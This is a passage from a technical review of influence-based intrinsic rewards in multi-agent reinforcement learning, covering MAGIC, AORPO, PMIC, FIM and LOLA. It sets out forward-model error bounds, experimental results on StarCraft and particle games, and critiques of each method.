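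Random policies can also make an action seem to influence a teammate when it doesn't. During training, MAGIC samples simulated actions from the policies' probabilities. Suppose B turns left or right with equal probability, whatever A does. If each branch makes its own random draw, half the time B will turn in different directions in the two branches, and A will earn a positive score for an action with no effect. Using the same random draws in every branch would prevent this. The error analysis by Yu and colleagues assumes either shared draws or a deterministic environment.

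### What the extra steps add

Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC on two families of tasks. The Multi-Agent Particle Environment is a set of simple games in which agents move around a plane, for example to catch prey together. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and its successor SMACv2, each agent controls one unit in a battle. They added MAGIC to standard model-free methods with a central critic, using MADDPG for the particle games and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, for StarCraft. All results are averages over five random seeds.

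| Method | Predator Prey, return | Six StarCraft maps, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG or MAPPO alone | 34.1 | 73.3% |
| With the influence reward | 42.9 | not tested |
| With SCIC | 45.4 | 78.1% |
| With MAGIC | 57.6 | 86.0% |

With ten predators instead of five, MAGIC's lead over SCIC was larger, at 51.2 to 34.9. Averaged over three particle games, MAGIC's return was 26.9% better than SCIC's. This average slightly overstates the improvement, because the largest relative gain, 36.4%, is a change from −1.1 to −0.7 in a game where all the returns are close to zero. In StarCraft, MAGIC gained most on the hard maps. It raised the win rate from SCIC's 72.6% to 83.4% on corridor, where the agents have to coordinate in a bottleneck, but only from 95.2% to 97.8% on 3s5z.

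To measure how much the extra steps contributed, the researchers cut the horizon to one and kept everything else the same. In Predator Prey, the return fell from 57.6 to 41.8, below SCIC and slightly below the original influence reward. Most of the difference comes from the second step, since a horizon of two gives 55.0. A teammate's own response can first show at that step, so the result is consistent with responses mattering more than pushes. However, the second step also gives a push more time to take effect.

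In StarCraft, the extra steps account for about half of MAGIC's gain over MAPPO. On three representative maps, MAPPO alone won 75.6% of battles on average, one-step MAGIC won 82.5% and three-step MAGIC won 88.8%. The gap between one and three steps was 10 percentage points on corridor but only 3 on 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six and the one-step version already won 92.4%.

### Why prediction errors grow

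Suppose the forward model is off by at most $\epsilon$ when it starts from a correct state. Suppose also that two states a distance $\delta$ apart lead to predictions at most $L\delta$ apart. An error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then carries over into the next prediction, where the model adds a new one:

$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H\le\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

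With $L = 1.2$, the limit is 3.6 times the one-step error after three steps and 26 times after ten. If $L$ is below 1, differences between states shrink with each step and the error levels off. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same growth rate and calls this the compounding-error problem.

Teammates can make these errors worse because their policies act on the predicted states. If the model places teammate B slightly too far left, B's policy may choose a different action there, and the next prediction then starts from a wrong position and a wrong action. In StarCraft, a small error in position can put an enemy just out of range, so a simulated teammate cannot attack it.

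*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews remedies for error growth and concludes that several help but none eliminates it. One remedy is to correct a long prediction periodically with real observations. A planning agent can do this because it observes the state its action leads to, but the remedy doesn't work for a counterfactual branch because nobody observes what would have happened.

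For MAGIC's score, Yu and colleagues derive a limit on the total damage. If $\epsilon^f_h$ and $\epsilon^b_h$ are the errors in the predicted state after $h$ steps in the factual branch and in branch $b$, the error in the score is at most

$$L_z\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,\frac1K\sum_{b=1}^{K}\big(\epsilon^f_h+\epsilon^b_h\big),$$

where $L_z$ limits how strongly a teammate's features react to an error in the state. The derivation uses only the triangle inequality: if each of two points moves a little, the distance between them changes by at most the sum of the two movements.

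This is a worst case, and the real error can be far smaller. At the third step in the aisle, B is in cell 3 in one branch and cell 2 in the other. If the model puts B one cell too far along in both branches, the predictions are 4 and 3, and the difference of one cell is still correct. If it puts B one cell too far back in the first branch only, both predictions are 2 and the estimated effect is zero. The score is wrong only in the second case, even though the total prediction error is smaller there.

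### Whether the model still picks out the actions that matter

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves the corresponding point about rewards, that the size of a model's error is weak evidence of whether it ranks actions correctly. Suppose silence leads to success 50% of the time and signalling 49.5%. A model that puts signalling at 50.5% is off by only one percentage point but wrongly ranks signalling above silence. The proof shows that this can happen with an arbitrarily small error. In the opposite construction, the model always mispredicts a feature of the next state that doesn't affect reward, so its error is as large as possible, but it still values every action correctly. In a third example, with three actions, the same model reliably compares one pair but not another.

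Yu and colleagues therefore report a second measure beside the prediction error. Their separability AUC (area under the curve) tests whether the predicted differences between branches pick out the actions that truly have large effects on teammates. It is the probability that the model predicts a larger difference for an action with a large true effect than for one with a small true effect. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

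The results below are averaged over the three representative StarCraft maps and listed by horizon. The first error row gives the forward model's mean squared error when all agents follow their policies, and the second gives it when the source agent's action has been replaced.

| Horizon in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 82.5% | 86.1% | 88.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
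| Separability AUC | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Error, normal actions | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.151 | 0.228 |
| Error, replaced action | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.218 | 0.345 |

Up to three steps, the benefit of looking further ahead outweighs the loss of accuracy. At eight steps, the predicted differences are hardly better than guesses, and the agents win slightly less often than with plain MAPPO (74.7% against 75.6%). At ten steps, they are 7 points behind. A bad estimate of influence can therefore be worse than none, because the agents keep earning rewards for predicted effects that aren't real.

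The forward model's error is consistently higher when the source agent's action has been replaced, by about 30% at one step and 50% at ten. This is probably because the model learns from the actions agents actually take, and a uniformly drawn alternative is often one they rarely take. Counterfactual branches therefore use the model where it is less accurate, so its error on ordinary data understates the error in an influence estimate.

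Yu and colleagues also deliberately made the forward model less accurate, keeping the horizon at three steps. They did this on the five-against-six map, where MAPPO alone wins 90.5% of games. Training the model for 5 rounds per iteration instead of 10 lowered its AUC from 0.91 to 0.74 and MAGIC's win rate from 95.6% to 91.2%. With 2 rounds, the AUC was 0.57 and the win rate 86.8%. Adding moderate noise to the model gave an AUC of 0.79 and a win rate of 91.5%, while heavy noise gave 0.55 and 82.4%. On this map, then, MAGIC needed an AUC of around 0.75 to improve on MAPPO alone.

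Using more branches also helps, up to a point. In Predator Prey, which has continuous actions, increasing the number of branches from 4 to 64 raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.89 and the return from 48.2 to 57.6. Increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

Randomness in the environment has the same effect as a poor model. On corridor, the researchers replaced some of each agent's chosen actions with random ones. With 5% of actions replaced, MAGIC won 75.8% of battles and SCIC won 64.1%. With 20% replaced, the AUC fell to 0.58, and the win rates of MAGIC (34.2%), SCIC (32.8%) and MAPPO (30.5%) were almost level.

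Yu and colleagues conclude that separability is a better guide than prediction error to whether the method will work, and that prediction error matters mainly because it reduces separability. Their tests don't fully establish this, because the two measures nearly always get worse together. Some of their results also fit the conclusion poorly. On corridor, agents with a ten-step horizon win 62.5% of battles, compared with 54.8% for MAPPO, despite an AUC of 0.49. This isn't visible in the table's averages because both long horizons fall well below MAPPO on the other two maps.

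The exception is more striking when the researchers delay the rewards on corridor by 12 steps. A three-step horizon then has an AUC of 0.82 and wins 26.5% of games. An eight-step horizon has an AUC of only 0.55 but wins 39.5%, the most of any horizon they tried. MAPPO wins 12.4%. Longer horizons also did better with shorter delays. The best was five steps for a delay of two, and eight for delays of four and six. It is not obvious why delaying rewards favours longer horizons, since the score contains no rewards and measures only where teammates end up. On this map, MAGIC must be helping in some way that doesn't depend on ranking actions correctly. One possibility is that the gate gives the agents extra reward after any promising step, almost regardless of the score.

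### The same errors in other multi-agent models

Three steps is a short horizon for recent multi-agent world models, which are forward models that also predict rewards and observations. *MetaMind* (2026) tested horizons from 5 to 20 steps on StarCraft tasks. Win rates generally rose as the horizon increased to 15 steps, notably on tasks where tactics take time to work and short rollouts end before the result. The benefit shrank at 20 steps, which the paper attributes to compounding errors.

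The two findings are compatible because MetaMind and MAGIC use their models for different purposes. MetaMind trains its policies on simulated experience, which is useful if it is broadly realistic. MAGIC takes the difference between two simulations, which may be small compared with the errors in either. The forward models also differ, and MAGIC's is simple and learns only from one-step errors. A horizon that suits one model and purpose is therefore a poor guide to what will suit another.

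Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, compared three world models on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. They ran each model forward 15 steps and drew the predicted robot beside the real one. The two older models, MAMBA and MARIE, produced visibly distorted bodies, sometimes as early as the fourth step. Their own model, DIMA, stayed close to the real robot for all 15 steps. The pictures come from one task, but the training results are consistent with them. On some tasks, agents trained in MAMBA or MARIE did no better than those trained with model-free methods known for needing a lot of data.

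DIMA takes in the agents' actions one at a time, and each action narrows down its prediction of the next state. The order should make no difference, since the agents act simultaneously. The researchers ran the model from the same starting state, feeding in the same actions in three different orders. The predictions looked alike for at least ten steps, and visible differences appeared at the twelfth. Unlike most checks on a forward model, this comparison doesn't require a real outcome, so it would also work on a counterfactual branch. It can reveal that a model is inconsistent, though a consistent model may still be wrong.

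When agents see only part of the environment, missing information adds to the error. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) derives an upper bound on the multi-step prediction error of a car that simulates traffic from its own viewpoint, and examines how much of that error comes from missing information. Cars can reduce this part of the error by sharing what they know.

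*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest counterpart to separability AUC. It tests how well a world model ranks sequences of joint actions by the team's total reward, comparing predicted and real rewards for 2,000 snippets of real play in each of 29 settings. Over eight steps, the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly, and the rank correlation was 0.81. Over 16 steps, the correlation fell to 0.65.

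Those figures probably overstate how well the model would estimate influence. Each snippet starts from its own state, so the model can do well just by recognising that some situations are more promising than others. An influence estimate has to compare different actions in the same situation. Zou and colleagues tested this in the five settings where they could restore the simulator to a given state. In all five, the action sequences the model picked came closer to the best available result than random picks did. Beating random choice is a low standard. The test was also simpler than MAGIC's task in one respect, because the sequences already specified every agent's actions and the model did not have to simulate anyone's response.

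### A separate rollout length for each teammate

MAGIC trains all the agents together, so it can run the teammates' real policies. Agents that train separately need a model of each teammate, and some teammates are easier to model than others. AORPO, the method in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), therefore gives each modelled agent its own rollout length. The word "opponent" in its name covers teammates too.

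In AORPO, an agent can see the other agents' past actions but not their policies. It can also send another agent a description of a state, which may be simulated, and get back the action that agent would take there. Zhang and colleagues therefore count both the steps taken in the real environment and the number of times an agent has to supply an action. They treat the second count as a communication load.

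Each agent learns a forward model and a separate model of every other agent. It then simulates rollouts of $k$ steps from states that really occurred and trains its policy on them. For teammate $j$, it uses the learned model for the first

$$n^j=\left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_{j'}\hat\epsilon^{\,j'}}{\hat\epsilon^{\,j}}\right\rfloor$$

steps, where $\hat\epsilon^{\,j}$ is the error of the model of $j$ and the brackets mean rounding down. For the remaining steps it asks the real teammate. Suppose $k$ is 10 and the models of three teammates have errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The agent simulates the first teammate for all 10 steps, the second for 5 and the third for 2.

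The rule comes from a bound on how far the expected return in the simulation can differ from the real one:

$$2r_{\max}\Big[\,k\,\epsilon_m+(k+1)\sum_{j\neq i}\hat\epsilon^{\,j}+\gamma^{k+1}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\Big(\epsilon^i_\pi+\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon^j_\pi\Big)\Big].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the error of the forward model, and each $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far an agent's policy has moved since it collected the data. The errors are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first two terms grow with rollout length, while the last shrinks because a longer rollout depends less on what outdated policies did. The errors of the teammate models add up, so one badly modelled teammate can make long rollouts inaccurate for every agent.

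In the example, simulating all three teammates for 10 steps would contribute 11 × 0.35 = 3.85 to the bracket. With the separate lengths, each teammate contributes about the same amount and the total is 1.75.

Both figures are too large for the bound to guarantee anything. In the normalised form that Zhang and colleagues use in their proof, two returns can never differ by more than $2r_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when the bracket is below 1. The bound shows why the rule is sensible but does not measure how accurate a given simulation is. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports an attempt to evaluate a bound of this kind using the training logs of 18 runs. The logs gave upper limits of 1.27 or more on the total variation error, which by definition cannot exceed 1. The logged quantity would also be above zero for a perfect model whenever the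 next observation contained new information.

The error that AORPO measures in practice differs from the total variation error used in its theory. When actions are discrete, the agent samples actions from its model of a teammate and counts how often they differ from the teammate's actual actions. If a teammate responds to a signal 80% of the time, even a perfect model will disagree with it 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, although the total variation error is zero. Under the rule, the agent therefore sends more queries to teammates that behave randomly, however well it has modelled them.

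Zhang and colleagues tested AORPO on cooperative particle games with two or three agents. In two games with complicated physics, it reached the final performance of the model-free methods MADDPG and MASAC after fewer steps in the real environment. In a third game with simple physics but teammates that are harder to predict, it needed fewer actions from other agents, even counting the queries made during simulation. The researchers report both savings as learning curves and give no overall figure for their size.

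A further comparison, in a navigation game, isolated the effect of giving each teammate a separate rollout length. Separate lengths accumulated less error than simulating every teammate for the whole rollout, and required fewer queries than consulting the real teammates every time. Agents trained this way performed as well as agents that always consulted their teammates, and avoided the drop in performance that occurred when agents relied on the models alone.

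AORPO uses a learned model of the teammate for the early steps of a rollout and the real teammate for the later ones. Policies learned faster in this order than in the opposite one, for rollouts of both 10 and 20 steps, even though early errors have more time to grow. Zhang and colleagues show that the opposite order has a smaller error bound, and its measured error was also smaller in long rollouts. Their explanation for the faster learning is that the simulation has reached unfamiliar states by the end of a rollout. The learned model's predictions are unrealistic there, but the agent can still learn from how the real teammate would act.

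That argument applies to training a policy, which is the only use AORPO makes of its rollouts. To estimate influence, an agent mainly needs to predict a teammate's first reactions correctly, because a mistake there can hide a real difference between branches or create a false one. This would favour querying the real teammate for the first steps and using the model for later ones.

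## Telling helpful influence from harmful influence

In the aisle example, robot A gets the same influence score for blocking B as for letting it pass, because the score measures only how much A changes B's future. Yu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a pursuit game in which one hunter sharply changes its partner's route, which moves the team away from a capture. Jaques and colleagues concede that their reward has the same weakness. They write that two agents handling an object together must influence each other a great deal, but that an agent may also be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". Whether the reward produces cooperation may therefore depend on the game and on how heavily the designer weights influence against the task reward.

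### Influence that a teammate can ignore

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids this problem. A listener can ignore any message and learns its movements only from task reward, so a speaker should gain influence only by sending something useful.

Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, agents that were more strongly influenced by messages tended to earn more task reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Squaring these figures shows that influence is associated with about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and only 12% in Harvest. It is also unclear whether influence causes the higher reward. An agent that has learned the game well may make better use of everything it observes, including messages, and collect more apples for other reasons.

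The argument also relies on repeated meetings, in which a lying speaker would lose its influence. Jaques and colleagues accept that it may not hold in one-off encounters. Some harmful messages can persist even when agents meet repeatedly, because the listener only has to gain on average. Suppose B gains 1 when A's signal is genuine and loses 0.5 on a wasted trip. B benefits on average from coming after every signal as long as more than a third of the signals are genuine. A could therefore send almost two false signals for each true one and keep its influence, and it would receive the influence reward for the false ones too.

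None of this helps with physical influence. B can disregard a signal, but it can't disregard a pallet across its aisle.

### Judging influence by a teammate's critic

A more direct test is whether an agent's actions raise its teammate's expected future reward. Jaques and colleagues suggest, as future work, a kind of "empathy" in which an agent simulates how its own actions change the future reward that a teammate's critic predicts.

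*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) presents two exploration rewards. EITI uses mutual information to measure how strongly one agent affects what happens to another. EDTI measures how much a teammate's expected return changes when the estimate includes the source agent's state and action. This change can be negative, so EDTI can measure harm as well as help.

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-motivated Agents*, also use the teammate's critic but test it differently. They criticise the original influence reward for ignoring the "quality" of influence, and propose favouring actions that bring teammates closer to their targets.

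Suppose the source agent has observed $o$ and taken action $a$. The algorithm copies teammate $j$'s critic and trains the copy on data in which the source agent's part is restricted to $o$ and $a$. The copy gets only four updates per step, so it stays close to the original. The algorithm then compares the copy's prediction $\tilde Q^{\,j}_{o,a}$ with the target that the original critic is learning to match:

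$$F=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tilde Q^{\,j}_{o,a}-y^j\big)^2\Big],\qquad y^j=r^j+\gamma\,Q^j_{\text{next}}.$$

The target $y^j$ is the reward the teammate just received plus the discounted value its critic predicts from the next step on. The source agent's policy then moves in the direction $\nabla J-\beta\nabla F$, which raises the agent's expected return $J$ and shrinks the gap $F$. The weight $\beta$ is 0.1 or 0.15, depending on the task.

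If B's target is 0.7, for example, a copy trained on signals might predict 0.65 and a copy trained on silences 0.35. The squared gaps are 0.0025 and 0.1225, so the method favours signalling.

However, the gap can be small even when the teammate is badly off. If A shuts B in a storeroom, B's target falls to zero, and a copy that correctly predicts zero has no gap. The square also penalises a prediction that is too high as much as one that is too low. $F$ therefore favours actions after which the teammate's critic is nearly right. This should help the teammate learn faster, which is part of what Fayad and Ibrahim want, but it helps the teammate earn more only if the target is high. The main deterrent to locking B up is the other term, $J$, because the team would move fewer crates.

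The measure partly reflects two of the three effects. A critic's prediction concerns the teammate's later situation, and the extra updates to the copy imitate a small part of the teammate's learning. The teammate's own policy does not change during the calculation.

### What the copied critics learn from

In Fayad and Ibrahim's procedure, B's responses enter only through the rewards and next states in the stored experience. They call the procedure a simulation of "counterfactual rollouts", but it has no forward model to predict the next state and no network to predict how B would respond to the alternative action.

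The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how the algorithm restricts the data to one observation and action, which the paper describes ambiguously. The algorithm could keep only the stored records in which the source agent actually observed $o$ and did $a$, or it could keep every record and overwrite the source agent's entries with $o$ and $a$.

Filtering keeps each action together with its real consequences. If A's choice depends only on its current observation, then the choice is random among occasions with the same observation, and comparing signals with silences gives an unbiased estimate for a given set of policies. But stored experience comes from many stages of training, so if A signalled more often late in training, when B had also become more helpful, signals would look better than they are. A's memory could create a similar bias if it affects A's choice but isn't recorded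 in the current observation. Matching records will also be scarce, since exact positions and velocities hardly ever recur. The algorithm would have to accept near matches or train the copy on very few examples.

Overwriting avoids the shortage but separates actions from their consequences. In the first warehouse example, signalling is worth 0.7 to the team and silence 0.3, and A does each half the time. If the algorithm relabels every record as a signal for one copy of the critic and as silence for the other, both copies learn from the same average value of 0.5. The relabelled data no longer show the effect of signalling, and collecting more would not help. Any remaining difference between the two copies would come from how the original critic already responded to signals and silences.

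Fayad and Ibrahim offer two estimators, one with a single network and one with a separate copied critic for each teammate. They checked both for bias with six agents over eight runs and found a "relatively small bias". After enough training, the separate copies became more accurate than the single network. A small bias is more consistent with filtering than with overwriting, unless the reference values came from data altered in the same way.

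### Where the critic-based method helped

These are the results against the strongest competing method in each comparison.

| Game and measure | With influence function | Competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Push-Box, score | 146.66 | 135.84 (EDTI) |
| Secret Room, score | 0.68 | 0.46 (EITI) |
| Speaker and listener, target reached | 90.3% | 84.0% (MADDPG) |
| Navigation with 3 agents, distance (lower is better) | 1.56 | 1.77 (MADDPG) |
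| Navigation with 6 agents, distance (lower is better) | 3.349 | 3.345 (MADDPG) |
| Physical deception, lead over adversary | 50.1 points | 55.2 points (MADDPG) |

The clearest gains are in Push-Box and Secret Room, where rewards are rare and agents must discover useful joint behaviour. The method also rewards agents for unusual behaviour, which helps exploration on its own, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the influence function.

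The speaker-and-listener game better isolates the effect of the influence function. The speaker knows which coloured landmark is correct, but only the listener can move there. The listener reached the landmark in 90.3% of episodes with the influence function and 32.0% without it. The speaker has little to do in this game except influence the listener.

In the navigation game, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. With six agents, the influence function made no difference to the distance to the landmarks, but collisions fell to 1.29 per episode, from 1.37 with MADDPG. According to an earlier version of the paper, only two agents, picked at random, used the method in this game. The other four were therefore unchanged, which may explain why the distance did not improve.

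In physical deception, two agents try to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark it is. The agents with the influence function reached the target in 95.2% of episodes, slightly more than MADDPG's 94.4%, but the adversary also reached it more often, in 45.1% of episodes instead of 39.2%. The method still did much better than DDPG, the simpler algorithm it builds on, whose agents led the adversary by only 9.9 percentage points.

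### Gating influence by the team's progress

MAGIC makes no attempt to judge whether a particular teammate benefits. It multiplies the influence score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the whole team's latest step went well. Yu and colleagues measure this with the team's advantage,

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $V$ is a critic of the team's situation. The advantage is positive if the reward and the new situation together are better than the critic expected. The algorithm subtracts the running average of $A_t$ and divides by its standard deviation, which gives $\bar A_t$. The gate and the intrinsic reward of agent $i$ are then

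$$\kappa_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar A_t}},\qquad r^{\text{int}}_{i,t}=\lambda\,\kappa_t\,c_i(t),$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.05 and $c_i(t)$ is the influence score after rescaling, with a maximum of 5. The critic $V$ learns only from task reward. If it also learned from the influence reward, agents could open the gate by earning influence.

The gate is 0.5 for an average step, 0.73 for a step one standard deviation above average, and 0.27 for a step one standard deviation below. It therefore shrinks the reward for harmful influence without eliminating it or turning it into a penalty. A large harmful effect can earn more than a small helpful one. With a score of 4 on a step one standard deviation below average, an agent receives 0.05 × 0.27 × 4 = 0.054. With a score of 1 on a step one standard deviation above average, it receives 0.037. The agent has to learn from the task reward that the first action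 was a mistake.

All agents share the same gate, which creates another problem. If B moves a crate while A blocks a third robot, the team's step looks good, and A earns a reward for blocking. Yu and colleagues tested a more specific gate that asks whether agent $i$'s own action was good for the team:

$$A_i^Q(t)=Q(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q\big(s_t,(a_t^{i,k},\mathbf a_t^{-i})\big).$$

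Here $Q$ predicts the team's future task reward from the state and everyone's actions. The formula compares the prediction for the actions the agents took with the average prediction over $K = 64$ alternative actions for agent $i$, keeping its teammates' current actions the same.

| Gate | Predator Prey, return | StarCraft corridor, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 77.5% |
| Agent-specific | 55.9 | 80.5% |
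| Shared | 57.6 | 83.4% |

The specific gate uses a better criterion in principle but performs slightly worse. The difference is too small to settle which gate is better with five seeds, since the specific gate's results have a standard deviation of 2.6 in Predator Prey and 3.9 on corridor. The shared gate's results varied much less in Predator Prey, with a standard deviation of 0.8. One likely reason is that the specific gate needs accurate predictions for actions that nobody took, while the shared gate uses only what happened.

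Even without a gate, rewarding influence raised the Predator Prey return well above the 34.1 of MADDPG alone, so rewarding it indiscriminately does more good than harm in this game. The gate matters most when the influence estimates are poor. When Yu and colleagues added severe random noise to the agents' positions and velocities after each step, the separability AUC fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The version without a gate then scored 14.2, below MADDPG's 21.4, while the gated version scored 22.8.

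This protection may depend little on telling helpful influence from harmful influence. When the scores are mostly noise, multiplying them by the gate still gives agents more reward on good steps than on bad ones, which alone could help them learn. Replacing the influence score with a constant would show how much of the gain comes from the gate by itself, but Yu and colleagues do not report this test.

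### When the added reward cannot change the best policy

Any intrinsic reward may lead agents to prefer a policy that earns more influence and completes less of the task. Yu and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out. Let $\Delta$ be the margin by which the best set of policies beats every other set in expected task return. Each of the $N$ agents can earn between 0 and $\lambda c_{\max}$ per step, where $c_{\max}$ is the maximum influence score, so the discounted total for the team is at most $N\lambda c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. An inferior set of policies can't gain more than this on the best one, which therefore stays best if

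$$\frac{N\lambda c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}<\Delta.$$

With the settings for the particle games, which include five agents and a discount factor of 0.95, the left side is 5 × 0.05 × 5 / 0.05 = 25. Episodes last only 25 steps, so the real maximum is closer to 18. Either figure is large compared with MAGIC's improvement over MADDPG in Predator Prey, which is 23.5 points of return.

The condition is even harder to meet than it looks from these numbers. A neural network's policy can change very slightly, which usually changes its expected return very slightly too, so there will nearly always be a second-best policy almost as good as the best one. That leaves almost no margin. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a limit on how far the added reward can distort the objective, rather than a general guarantee about what the agents will learn. The limit follows from the small weight and the cap on the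 score, and would be the same without the gate.

### Rewarding coordination only in good runs

Harm can also come from agents that coordinate well on the wrong thing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, show this with Wildlife Rescue, a game in which two agents choose among three animals. The team's reward depends on which animal each agent goes to:

| | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
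| **Animal 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Animal 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Animal 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start with animal 3 and earn 5. If one switches to animal 2, they earn 6, and if the other follows, they earn 7. From there, if only one agent switches to animal 1, the reward falls to −30, so they have to switch together to earn 11. A reward for coordination makes it harder to leave animal 2, because agents that both choose it are as well coordinated as agents that both choose animal 1. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that maximise mutual information, and both settled on inferior rescues more often than PMIC did.

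Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration (PMIC) rewards coordination that resembles the team's best runs and penalises coordination that resembles the rest. A run goes into a positive store if its return is higher than both the recent average and the lowest return already in that store. Otherwise it goes into a negative store. Once the positive store is full, each new run replaces the one with the lowest return, so the standard rises as the team improves.

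Two neural networks then estimate the mutual information between the state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf a$ of all agents. The network trained on the positive store gives a lower bound, $I^+$. Raising a lower bound is safe because the true value must be at least as high. The network trained on the negative store gives an upper bound, $I^-$, which is safe to lower for the corresponding reason. The intrinsic reward is

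$$r_t^{\text{PMIC}}=\alpha\,I^+(s_t;\mathbf a_t)-\beta\,I^-(s_t;\mathbf a_t).$$

This measures how closely the whole team's actions fit the situation. It does not vary one agent's action, so it cannot show which agent influenced which.

Li and colleagues tested the two halves separately. They trained the first network only on runs in which both agents caught the best animal, then used it to guide a new team, which quickly learned to do the same. When they trained it on runs in which both caught the worst animal, the new team settled on the inferior result. To test the second half, they began penalising mutual information in a team stuck on an inferior rescue, and the team's reward gradually rose. When they kept all runs in one ordinary store, neither network gave useful guidance.

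Li and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee and say that performance depends heavily on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which must be tuned for each environment. This may explain why PMIC did less well when Yu and colleagues ran it, averaging 69.4% on their six StarCraft maps compared with 73.3% for plain MAPPO. It beat MAPPO only on corridor. Yu and colleagues also object that PMIC sorts whole runs, so if A blocks B early in a run that the team later wins, the blocking still goes into the positive store. MAGIC's gate avoids this because it evaluates each step, but it relies on a critic's estimate of whether a step is good before the run is over.

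### Directing influence at the task instead of at teammates

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing parts of the environment that are hard to change, whether or not this affects a teammate's behaviour. Their method, FIM, treats the state as a list of numbers, such as the position of a box or the health of an enemy. For each number $s^d$, a learned forward model predicts how much it will change after the agents' real actions. The model then predicts the change again with one agent's action replaced by a random one, and FIM adds up the differences over all agents:

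$$\text{Inf}^d_t=\sum_i\Big(\big|\hat s^{\,d}_{t+1}(\mathbf a_t)-s^d_t\big|-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a^i}\Big[\big|\hat s^{\,d}_{t+1}(\tilde a^i,\mathbf a^{-i}_t)-s^d_t\big|\Big]\Big).$$

Suppose a box moves one cell only if two robots push it, and each robot has five possible actions. If both push, the box moves 1. If one robot acted at random instead, it would push a fifth of the time and the box would move 0.2 on average. Each robot therefore contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, for a total score of 1.6. If only one robot pushes, the box doesn't move. If the idle robot had acted at random, the box would have moved 0.2 on average, so the total score is −0.2. The score therefore favours joint pushing and slightly penalises a robot that leaves its partner to push alone.

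Before using these scores as a reward, FIM gives more weight to parts of the state whose changes vary little. It also multiplies each score by a running total of recent influence on the same part, so agents get more reward for continuing to influence one box than for switching between two.

Park and colleagues tested this in Push-2-Box, where two agents must push either of two boxes to a wall and get no reward until a box reaches it. Only the full method solved the task. Without the weights, the agents directed too much of their influence at things like their own positions, and without the running total they did not keep to one box. An earlier method with the box positions hand-picked as its target also failed. FIM also had the highest success rates on StarCraft and simulated football, although giving the intrinsic reward too much weight made training unstable.

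FIM assumes that hard-to-change parts of the environment are worth changing, without testing whether the influence helps. In StarCraft this worked well for the enemies' health, which falls substantially only when several agents attack the same enemy. But as training went on, FIM also gave more weight to the health of the agents' own teammates, which had stayed stable because the agents avoided fighting. The formula uses only the size of a change, not its direction, so agents can earn intrinsic reward when their teammates get hurt. Park and colleagues see a benefit in this because it encourages agents to engage the enemy. That is reasonable when winning requires a fight, but in a game where the team could succeed without losses, the same reward would favour harming teammates.

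## Simulating how teammates will learn

The methods described so far estimate how a teammate would respond under its current policy. But that policy keeps changing during training, partly because of what the source agent does. For example, B becomes less willing to come when A sends false signals. An agent can predict its teammate's next policy and adapt to it, or it can influence what the teammate learns, which is called opponent shaping.

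### The extra term in LOLA

The LOLA update of Foerster and colleagues starts from a guess about how the other agent learns. It assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, which changes its parameters in whatever direction increases its own value:

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of agent 2's learning step. For a small step, agent 1's value afterwards follows from a first-order approximation:

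$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The last product combines how agent 2's policy will move with how much that movement is worth to agent 1. Both factors depend on $\theta^1$, but Foerster and colleagues differentiate only the first, because their aim is to influence the direction of agent 2's learning. With $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size, the update is

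$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

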